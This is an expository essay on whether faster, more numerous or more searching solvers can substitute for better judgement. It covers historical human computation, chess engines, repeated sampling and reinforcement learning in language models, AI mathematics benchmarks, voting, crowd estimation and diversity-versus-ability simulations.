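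Babbage explains the method with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The differences between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 more than the last. Someone who has never multiplied can continue the table by adding 2 to 9 to get 11, then adding 11 to 25 to get 36, and can go on this way indefinitely.

A table made this way is a dependent chain, because each entry is calculated from the one before. But a mathematician can break the chain by working out a new starting point. For example, the square of 1,001 is 1,002,001, and the difference to the next square is 2,003. With these two numbers, a second calculator can start without waiting for the first to finish the previous thousand entries. So part of the mathematicians' job was to make the work divisible before it was handed out.

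De Prony also had two workshops do the same calculations separately and compare results. This catches a slip by either workshop, but not a mistake in a formula that both used.

De Prony could have produced the tables alone if he had lived long enough. Without the formulas, the calculators could have added and subtracted for centuries without producing them, unless some of them had learned the mathematics. As with Bostrom's poodles, the program came from elsewhere, but here the people who wrote it belonged to the group. The group did work that no member could have done in a lifetime, using only ideas that at least one member could understand.

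Dividing the work also saves skilled workers' time. Babbage calculates that pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much if the best-paid worker in the factory did every step, even if he were just as quick at all of them. De Prony's mathematicians likewise spent none of their time on addition. Because the human calculators' work took no judgement, Babbage thought a machine could do it. Daston (2018) quotes his suggestion that people would then only have to copy down the figures as the machine produced them.

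### One fast solver against many slow ones

A solver a thousand times faster than each of a thousand workers can do their work in turn, like the lone aircraft designer with her notebooks, but it does an hour of each worker's work in only 3.6 seconds. If it can store all the notes and switch between them quickly, it keeps up with the whole group.

A thousand slow workers can't always keep up with the fast solver. Suppose the task is to start with 3, square it, divide by a certain 300-digit number, keep the remainder, and then do the same to the remainder, a billion times in all. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra workers can do little except help with the arithmetic inside a single step. The fast solver finishes a thousand times sooner. If the 300-digit number is the product of two large primes, anyone who knows the primes can get the answer with a few thousand multiplications,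 which saves far more work than a thousandfold increase in speed would make up for. Experiments with teams of AI agents have found a similar contrast between divisible and sequential tasks.

Katja Grace infers in *Superintelligence 5* that a comparable fast intelligence can do whatever a collective can. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people would find it only a little sooner than one. She adds that organisations tend to be slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company must have done any thinking it contributes, such as deciding where to post staff, months before.

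The inference is weaker when the work involves the outside world. A thousand laboratories can grow a thousand cultures of bacteria on the same day, while a fast mind with one laboratory might have to grow them one after another. It could direct a thousand automated laboratories, but then it would be relying on more than speed. Even in Grace's example, web pages would not load faster for a person who thought ten times faster.

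Grace answers her own counterexample of varied groups by saying that one fast system could vary its approach over time. Her answer is convincing for knowledge that comes from books. The lone aircraft designer would need 250 years to learn the fifty specialities, but a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would need about nine days. Learning to treat patients would take longer, because the patients would still recover at their usual speed.

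Her answer needs more than speed to account for different approaches. Someone who has already seen one solution finds it hard to look at the problem afresh, so thinking faster may only lead them to repeat the same mistake sooner. A digital mind might get around this by restarting from a copy saved before it saw the problem, or its designers could edit how it thinks. But a mind that can think in many different ways differs from one person's mind in more than speed.

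### What more researchers have achieved

Science and industry have long been adding researchers, so there are measurements of what the extra workers achieve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It found that keeping up the usual doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk magazine's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the paper's conclusion, also reports its figures for farming. Yields of major American crops grew at a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between 6 and 24 times, depending on the crop.

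Despite these results, today's researchers may achieve as much in absolute terms as earlier ones did, or more. The twenty-first doubling of chip density adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first. Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages, which makes sense for living standards, but by that measure a researcher has to achieve more each year to stay equally productive. Their figures also compare different decades, so they can't show what would have happened if the chip industry had hired 18 times as many people in 1971.

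Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* debated why extra scientists seem to achieve so little. One had compared four lists of important advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed and citations go mainly to people who are already cited. His analysis was not online for others to check. Such lists may also be misleading, because their compilers tend to pick a similar number of highlights from each period, however much was discovered.

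Others replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave his field as an example. The first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet on a surface and attaching a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment needed a stack of several perfectly clean layers, and each of his experiments was harder than the last. He also asked whether science would progress as fast as it does now if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s. This is a good objection to the claim that extra scientists add nothing, but the way science is organised could still waste much of what they add. Another commenter pointed out that each explanation fits the facts and seems obvious to some people.

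Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the decline occurred because research took in less able people as it expanded. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings. For example, researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that the people on the margin are less able than average. If the estimate is right, a researcher's average output would have halved even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. That is still much smaller than the 18-fold change in the chip industry. The effect also wouldn't apply to machines, because every copy of a program is equally able.

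*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) argues that research has not become less productive. Over 45 years, the average number of patents American firms produced for a given amount of research went up, but the firms' growth fell after allowing for growth in their patents. According to an article in *Asterisk*, an earlier version of the study found three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of research as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The article concludes that the problem is that markets no longer reward the most innovative firms with more customers.

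Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent more because the law or their legal strategy has changed. The stock-market value of the average patent has also fallen. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good ideas less, but we would also expect it if the ideas were less useful. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the difference between these explanations matters for plans to add large numbers of AI researchers. If Bloom and colleagues are right, more researchers could make up for the fall in each one's productivity, but if the problem is that markets reward good ideas less, many of the extra ideas might never be used.

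The cause also affects how one fast solver compares with many slow ones. If scientists can't keep up with one another's work, a fast mind would have an advantage, because it would at least know what it had already discovered. If the easy problems are running out, a fast mind would use them up too, and then face the same hard ones as a large group.

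## How much search better judgement can replace

A solver with a hard problem can search through more possibilities or use better judgement. Judgement here means picking out the promising options and telling how good a position is without following it to the end. Extra speed and extra workers allow more search. If they can also make up for poor judgement, then better judgement is only a difference of degree.

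In chess, good judgement can replace a great deal of search. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining 35<sup>4</sup> positions, or about 1.5 million. A player who can see at a glance which three moves deserve attention in each position can look 13 moves ahead by examining about as many positions (3<sup>13</sup>, or 1.6 million). A program that considered every move would examine about 10<sup>20</sup> positions to look that far, which would take nearly 19,000 years at 200 million positions a second.

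The program can save most of that time by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, which never changes its final choice. If it always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 66 billion positions, which takes five and a half minutes. But it then has to estimate which moves are best before examining them, so part of the saving again depends on judgement.

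### What the games measured

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, examining up to about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov can't have examined more than a few. The match was close even though Deep Blue could examine tens of millions of times as many positions, so Kasparov's judgement made up for nearly all of his disadvantage in search. Deep Blue had some judgement too, because its engineers, with help from grandmasters, had built thousands of features into the formula that scored positions. If the formula had only counted pieces, Deep Blue would have had to search deeper to play as well.

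Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero relied much more on judgement. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing about 44 million games against itself. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. But AlphaZero did much more computing on each position, using special chips to run it through a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training.

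Much of AlphaZero's judgement also came from search, done in training before the match began. At each move of a practice game it looked ahead, and training then adjusted the network so that its first guess was closer to the move the search had selected. The next search then started from better guesses.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-type programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. The boards were small, at most nine by nine. A program trained with ten times as much computing needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well, until there was no search left to cut. The money is probably better spent on search if only one game must be played well, but training a better player would be cheaper for millions of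 games.

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed search during play in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used Stockfish to score the moves in ten million games and trained a network to predict the scores. The network played whichever move had the highest predicted score. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength. But it had learned its judgement from billions of short searches by Stockfish.

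Judgement therefore looks like stored search, and in principle a weaker chess player could replace it by searching more. A program that can only recognise checkmates and draws could play perfectly by searching to the end of every game. But chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions, and looking at each one once at Deep Blue's speed would take more than a trillion trillion years. In practice, then, the program differs from Kasparov in kind, even though the difference is in principle only one of degree.

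### Asking again

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The simplest way to search is to ask the question repeatedly, which researchers call repeated sampling. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 1,000 almost certainly include one. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

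In a small example from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the research organisation Epoch AI scored two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight different problems.

Bradley Brown and colleagues took the method much further in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% with a single attempt at each and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in one attempt. A tiny model solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. But models from the same family solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

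These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so the solver still needs a way to recognise the right one. Automatic tests can do this for programs. Without such a check, Brown and colleagues found that choosing an answer by a vote, or with a model trained to score answers, improved results little after a few hundred attempts. A weak solver therefore needs some judgement to benefit from making many attempts, as does a human crowd playing chess, which has to choose among its members' suggestions.

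### Does training add new solutions?

Developers improve many language models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only helps it solve those it already could in fewer attempts.

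Trained models did better than the base models they had started from when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them. In one comparison, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. The base model's success wasn't just lucky guessing, because it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest problems it solved in a set of school arithmetic.

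Training can even make a model stop finding some solutions. In one run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. This is probably because the model learned to favour its usual approach and rarely tried the odd one that a few problems need.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly gives a model judgement that saves attempts, and a base model can make up for lacking it by trying more often. The number of extra attempts it needs varies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give figures for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On 120 AIME problems, the trained version solved 19.3% in one attempt, while the base version solved 10% in one but overtook it with 30% in sixteen. On an easier set of 500 problems, the base version solved 82.9% in sixteen attempts, slightly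 fewer than the 84.4% that the trained version solved in one.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the points in a solution where the trained model's better judgement matters. They had the base model write the solution, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These insertions made up only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain on the AIME problems. Just starting the base model's solution with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The base model could apparently write most of a solution itself and needed help with only a few decisions. Those decisions affected everything it wrote afterwards, though, and its solutions became nearly twice as long.

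The same benefit might be possible without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a base model can match the single-attempt results of reinforcement learning if the sampling method favours whole answers to which the model already assigns high probability. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, it raised the score on the easier set from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the trained model's score, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

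The replies to Yue and colleagues start from a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score, so training has no better attempt to make more likely, and the model learns nothing from the hardest problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with a teacher that supplied worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked twenty problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts, or not at all in 256, and trained it on the teacher's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. A few worked solutions can therefore extend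 the range of problems a model solves, but the new ideas came from the teacher, as the formulas for de Prony's calculators came from his mathematicians. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model can solve problems its base model could not if it learns from a stronger model's solutions.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen3-4B without giving it any solutions. Their puzzles ask for a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen it before. At first, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers began by rewarding programs for each test case they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply,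 and by the end it solved all the test puzzles.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add solutions, though the comparison with 128 attempts is uneven. Each training step normally used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or about 346,000 attempts over 450 steps. Partial credit also gave hints by showing which failures were closer to success. Still, 346,000 attempts by separate copies of the base model might have achieved nothing, because no copy would have learned from another's partial success. No feasible test could show that the original model had direct reach to these puzzles, but it had indirect reach through training that made it a better solver. On other programming tasks, however, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder or recombined versions of what they had learned but did poorly when a problem needed a different approach.

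Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, estimates that about two-thirds of the studies it covers mainly report better results with one attempt, while about a third report that the model can solve more problems when given many attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training mostly helps the base model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, but may produce new abilities on problems near the limit of what it can do.

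### Sixty-eight open problems

Most of these experiments use problems with known answers. Open problems are a harder test, but people tend to announce their successes and not their failures. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of AI attempts at the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 1 to 2% of attempts had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

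*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

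A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers had set Astra's budget using an older model's prices because Astra's weren't yet public, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

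A score of two against zero is weak evidence about any one rival. A model with a 3% chance on every conjecture, which is about Astra's score, would still solve none of the 68 one time in eight. But the researchers also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets:

| Conjecture | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
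| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solves conjectures 74 and 126 so reliably that four equally good rivals would be very unlikely to all fail at both, as these four did. But the test doesn't show how much better Astra is. All the extra attempts used Astra, so the rivals might have needed ten attempts or ten million. A rival with a 10% chance of solving each conjecture would fail at both about four times out of five. Ten attempts at conjecture 74 would give that rival a 65% chance of solving it, for at most $3,000.

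The rivals may also have had good ideas that they couldn't turn into Lean proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Of Astra's extra attempts, 172 were at 56 other conjectures, and all 172 failed. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That is twelve more than Astra had solved, and at least five of the twelve must be among the 56 on which it had failed repeatedly. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the release came from a single unreleased model, which tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt, and used an average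 of three hours' worth of computing per solution. This sounds more like the result of better judgement than of much more search. But a model can explore many approaches within one attempt, and the amount of computing done in three hours depends on the number of chips.

### A small chance or none

If an attempt costs $300 and succeeds one time in a hundred, a solution costs $30,000 on average. At one in a million it costs $300 million, and at one in a billion, $300 billion. A weaker solver with some chance of success can make up for poor judgement with more attempts, unless the chance is so low that nobody can pay for enough of them. The difference is then one of kind in practice, as it would be if the chance were zero.

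First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, shows how expensive search can be. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten problems. Asking Astra directly produced seven correct answers for $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model but does much more computing, got nine right for $1,888, about 52 times as much. A system based on a weaker model, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and got none right. The comparison is rough because there were only ten problems and the systems differed in design as well as in their models.

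A language model's chance of writing a given solution is rarely zero, because the model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. (Many tests, including those of Yue and colleagues, exclude the least likely tokens, which can make the chance zero.) Yue and colleagues accept that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of randomly producing one particular 1,000-token solution is one in 10<sup>5,000</sup>. Saying that a base model could already produce a solution therefore means little unless it does so in a feasible number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' base models needed at most a thousand or so, which is feasible.

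Failures alone can't show whether a solver has a small chance of success or none. After a long run of n failures, the chance per attempt could still be about 3/n, because a solver with that chance would fail n times in a row about one time in twenty. The 128 failures on one of Sun and colleagues' puzzles are compatible with a chance of about 2.3%. Ruling out a chance of one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, which would cost $900 million at $300 each. Astra's 172 failures are less conclusive than the total suggests, because they come to only about three per conjecture, and a solver that succeeds half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

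The chance of success per attempt also depends on how the test is run. The word "Alright" raised the base model's success rate on the AIME problems from 10% to 13.2%. Astra's only solution of conjecture 571 cost $617, so attempts that stop at $300 might never find it, no matter how many are run. A solver can therefore appear to lack an ability when it only needs the right prompt or more time per attempt.

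A single success is much more informative, because it proves that the chance of solving the problem is above zero. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open problem that people first solved with GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4, and all three solved it at least some of the time.

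## How pooling answers makes a crowd more accurate

Many people can each attempt a problem once, instead of one solver attempting it many times. If they don't talk to one another, somebody needs a rule for combining their answers, and the gain from adding people depends mostly on that rule.

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) explains how a group's potential changes with its size for three of his types. The University of Oregon course notes *Task performance* cover the fourth type in the table, the compensatory task.

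| Type of task | The group's result | Example | Effect of extra members on potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | The best member's answer | Solving a puzzle | Raises it, by less each time |
| Compensatory | The average of all answers | Guessing a weight | Raises it by reducing random error |
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Pulling a rope | Raises it in proportion |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member's performance | Climbing on one rope | Lowers it |

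In a conjunctive task, where every member must succeed, a group does worse than a typical member. If each of ten climbers has a 95% chance of getting past an overhang, the chance that all ten do is only 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Stronger climbers can reduce this loss by going first and fixing ropes for the others.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, classify a task as compensatory or disjunctive by the rule that turns individual answers into a group answer, rather than by the task itself. For example, guessing a weight is compensatory if someone averages the guesses, but disjunctive if a judge who knows the weight picks the closest guess.

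### When one right answer is enough

The formula for repeated attempts also works for people. If each of N people independently has a chance p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If thirty people each have a 10% chance, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon used this formula in 1955 to predict how often real groups should succeed. The gain from each new member shrinks quickly. If everyone has a 50% chance, a second person raises the group's chance to 75% and a third to 87.5%, but a twenty-first adds only about one chance in two million.

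The group also has to pick out the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck say some problems have a "eureka effect", meaning people recognise the solution as soon as they see it. Without this effect, the extra answers may only make the choice harder. *The more the merrier?*, a study of nominal groups, found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to prove right.

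An average chance of 10% can also be misleading. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance on the other half. Thirty people will then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if everyone had a 10% chance on every problem. Adding more people doesn't help with problems that no one has any chance of solving.

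### Taking a vote

When nobody can recognise the right answer, the members can vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often the majority is right when there are two options and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing the right one. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter.

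The same calculation gives 75% for eleven voters and about 98% for 101. Numbers can also make up for ability, since 17 of these voters do as well as one person who is right 80% of the time. But the effect reverses if each voter is right less than half the time. With p at 40%, eleven voters choose correctly only 25% of the time, and 101 voters about 2%. (With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most popular. If 40% of people choose it and the rest split evenly among five wrong answers, a large crowd will nearly always get it right.)

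Most committees face some questions on which their members do better than chance and some on which they do worse. In medicine, according to Galesic's *Social learning strategies*, doctors are right 81% of the time on easy cases and 41% on hard ones. If 60% of cases are easy, one doctor is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven doctors 71%. A majority of 101 doctors is right only 61% of the time, because it gets almost every easy case right and almost every hard case wrong. According to *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), a report on research by Galesic and her colleagues, groups of about five to seven are likely to do better than larger ones at this kind of decision. The advantage of smaller groups depends on the mix of cases, and a hospital that could identify the hard cases would do better to handle them differently.

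### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a quantity, a group can average its members' guesses. Suppose each guess is the true value plus a random error that is zero on average and independent of the others. If each error has variance (average squared error) σ², the sum of N errors has variance Nσ², because the variances of independent errors add. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√N, so the average of a hundred guesses typically has a tenth of the error of a single guess.

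The standard example comes from the scientist Francis Galton, who in 1907 analysed a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth. Visitors had guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and Galton had 787 legible tickets. The median guess, with as many guesses above it as below, was 1,207 pounds. The true weight was 1,198 pounds, so the median was off by 0.8%. About half the visitors were off by more than 37 pounds, or 3%.

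The crowd did much better than its typical member, which is weak synergy, but it didn't beat its best member. Judging by the spread of the guesses, perhaps a hundred visitors came at least as close as the median did. The advantage of the median was that nobody had to know in advance who they were.

With an odd number of guesses, the median is always one of the guesses, so a visitor must have written 1,207 on a ticket. The winning answer in a vote on a single question must also be one that some member gave. But an average can be more accurate than every member's answer. If two people guess 80 and 120 and the truth is 100, both are off by 20, but their average is right.

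This works because the two guesses are on opposite sides of the truth. If both are on the same side, as with 110 and 130, the average of 120 is better than one guess and worse than the other. In general, the squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their guesses around the average. For 110 and 130, that is 500 − 100 = 400, an error of 20. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' mean squared error, and for the same individual accuracy, averaging helps more when the guesses differ more.

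Votes can also beat every member over a whole test. Suppose three people each get seven out of ten questions right, and no two of them miss the same question. At least two people are then right on every question, so the majority scores ten. Each answer came from a member, but no member gave all ten. (On connected questions, the majority's answers can even contradict one another.)

### Why a hundred people may count as nine

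Suppose the ox's thick coat makes everyone guess 50 pounds too high, on top of their individual errors. The average will then be about 50 pounds too high whether 787 people guess or 787 million. With a shared bias b, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/N,

and extra people only reduce the second term.

Errors can also be partly shared. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum now contains N terms of σ², one for each member, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², for the ways of pairing each member with another. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

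σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

A smaller group with independent errors would have the same variance if its size were

N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

A group of n members whose errors have an average correlation of r has an effective size of n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 members count as about 9 independent members and 1,000 count as 9.9. The effective size can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case. Reducing the correlation can therefore improve accuracy more than adding people. Twenty members with a correlation of 0.02, for example, count as more than 14.

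People who never talk may still make the same mistakes because they read the same newspapers or use the same rule of thumb. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that errors are also correlated when some questions are harder than others. Even if members err independently on each question, most of them will err in the same direction on a misleading one. In their test on language models, such shared errors made up about 87% of the squared error in rough numerical estimates.

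### Varied solvers against able ones

A diverse group may do better than a group of more accurate but similar members, because its members' errors are less correlated. Page and the economist Lu Hong went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), reporting that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent solvers did better than a team of the best individual solvers.

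Their evidence was mainly a computer simulation. It has 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height that represents the quality of a possible solution. Each solver has three jumps, such as 3, 7 and 12 places to the right. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a jump leads to a higher point, and stops when none of them does. Solvers in a group don't discuss their work. Each starts where the one before it stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can reach a higher point.

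In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with all 1,320 solvers that have three different jumps of up to 12 places. They ran it on 1,000 random circles, with heights from 1 to 100. Nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best. The difference was small, but the random group won on 97.6% of the circles. The best solvers were too similar. On one circle, the top nine had only five different jumps between them, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

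*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this works. Four designs for a product are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann knows how to turn the first design into the second and the third into the fourth. Ben can only turn the second into the third, and Cara can only turn the first into the second. The table shows which design they reach from each starting design.

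| Who works on it | From 25 | From 50 | From 75 | From 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ben | 25 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Cara | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Ann and a copy of Ann | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ben and Cara | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 81.25 |
| Ann and Ben | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ann is the best of the three, but a copy of her adds nothing, because both get stuck at 50. Ben gets her past that point. Romaniega writes that a group without the best solver can't outperform that solver in this example. This is true of finding the best design, which Ben and Cara never reach unless they start with it. But Ben and Cara together have a higher average than Ann, and Hong and Page compare groups by their averages.

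### Thompson's criticism

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain their results. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes both the theorem and the simulation, and argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that any other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that copies of a solver do no better than one. It follows that the whole pool working together always succeeds, while any number of copies of the best solver sometimes fail.

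The theorem's random selection makes this harder to see. Thompson gives an example with six different solvers and unlimited copies of each. If you pick fifty at random, you will almost certainly get all six. If you instead pick 10,000 at random and keep the best fifty, you will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best solver. The theorem therefore compares a group that includes every different solver with a group that in effect has only one. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because people are not identical copies of each other.

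She also found that the theorem was false as stated, because it fails if two solutions can be equally good. Grim and colleagues say that adding a condition about ties easily fixes this, and cite a 2015 reply by Page. Her main objection to the theorem still seems right, but it doesn't affect the simulation, where the nine best solvers are all different.

Thompson attributes the simulation's result to randomness, which also helps in many computer algorithms. Groups she picked for the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random group. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) says she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but finds her discussion of randomness valuable.

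Grim and colleagues convincingly answer the point about randomness. The diversity score that Thompson took from Hong and Page compares jumps position by position, so a solver with jumps 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with jumps 3, 1 and 2. A group can therefore get the highest score with few different jumps. When Grim and colleagues instead picked groups to cover as many jumps as possible, those groups did significantly better than random ones.

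Another reason to be careful with the result is how many of the available jumps random groups cover. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that nearly half of all random groups of ten have all twelve jumps between them. These groups can search almost exhaustively, which would be impossible in a field with thousands of methods.

Grim and colleagues found that doing well on one random circle doesn't predict how a solver will do on the next, so the "best" solvers are only the luckiest. They made smoother circles by giving random heights only to some points and drawing straight lines between them. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the group of the best solvers won, but only narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Solvers who did well once on these circles tended to do well again, so it makes more sense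 to call them experts.

Random groups regained the lead when solvers could have a wider range of jumps, up to 24 places long with random points eight places apart on average. Reijula and Kuorikoski got similar results by adding a sequence of rising steps that solvers could climb with the right jumps. The best solvers outperformed random groups when groups were small and when the climb took only a few different jumps, while random groups had a slight advantage when groups were larger and the climb took more different jumps.

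All of these are simulations, and they provide little evidence of how often real problems are of one type or the other. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research as showing that diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability matters more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. We would expect this from the formulas, since different errors cancel out in an average, but a hard mathematical problem needs at least one person with some chance of solving it.

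### Whether more guesses can replace more people

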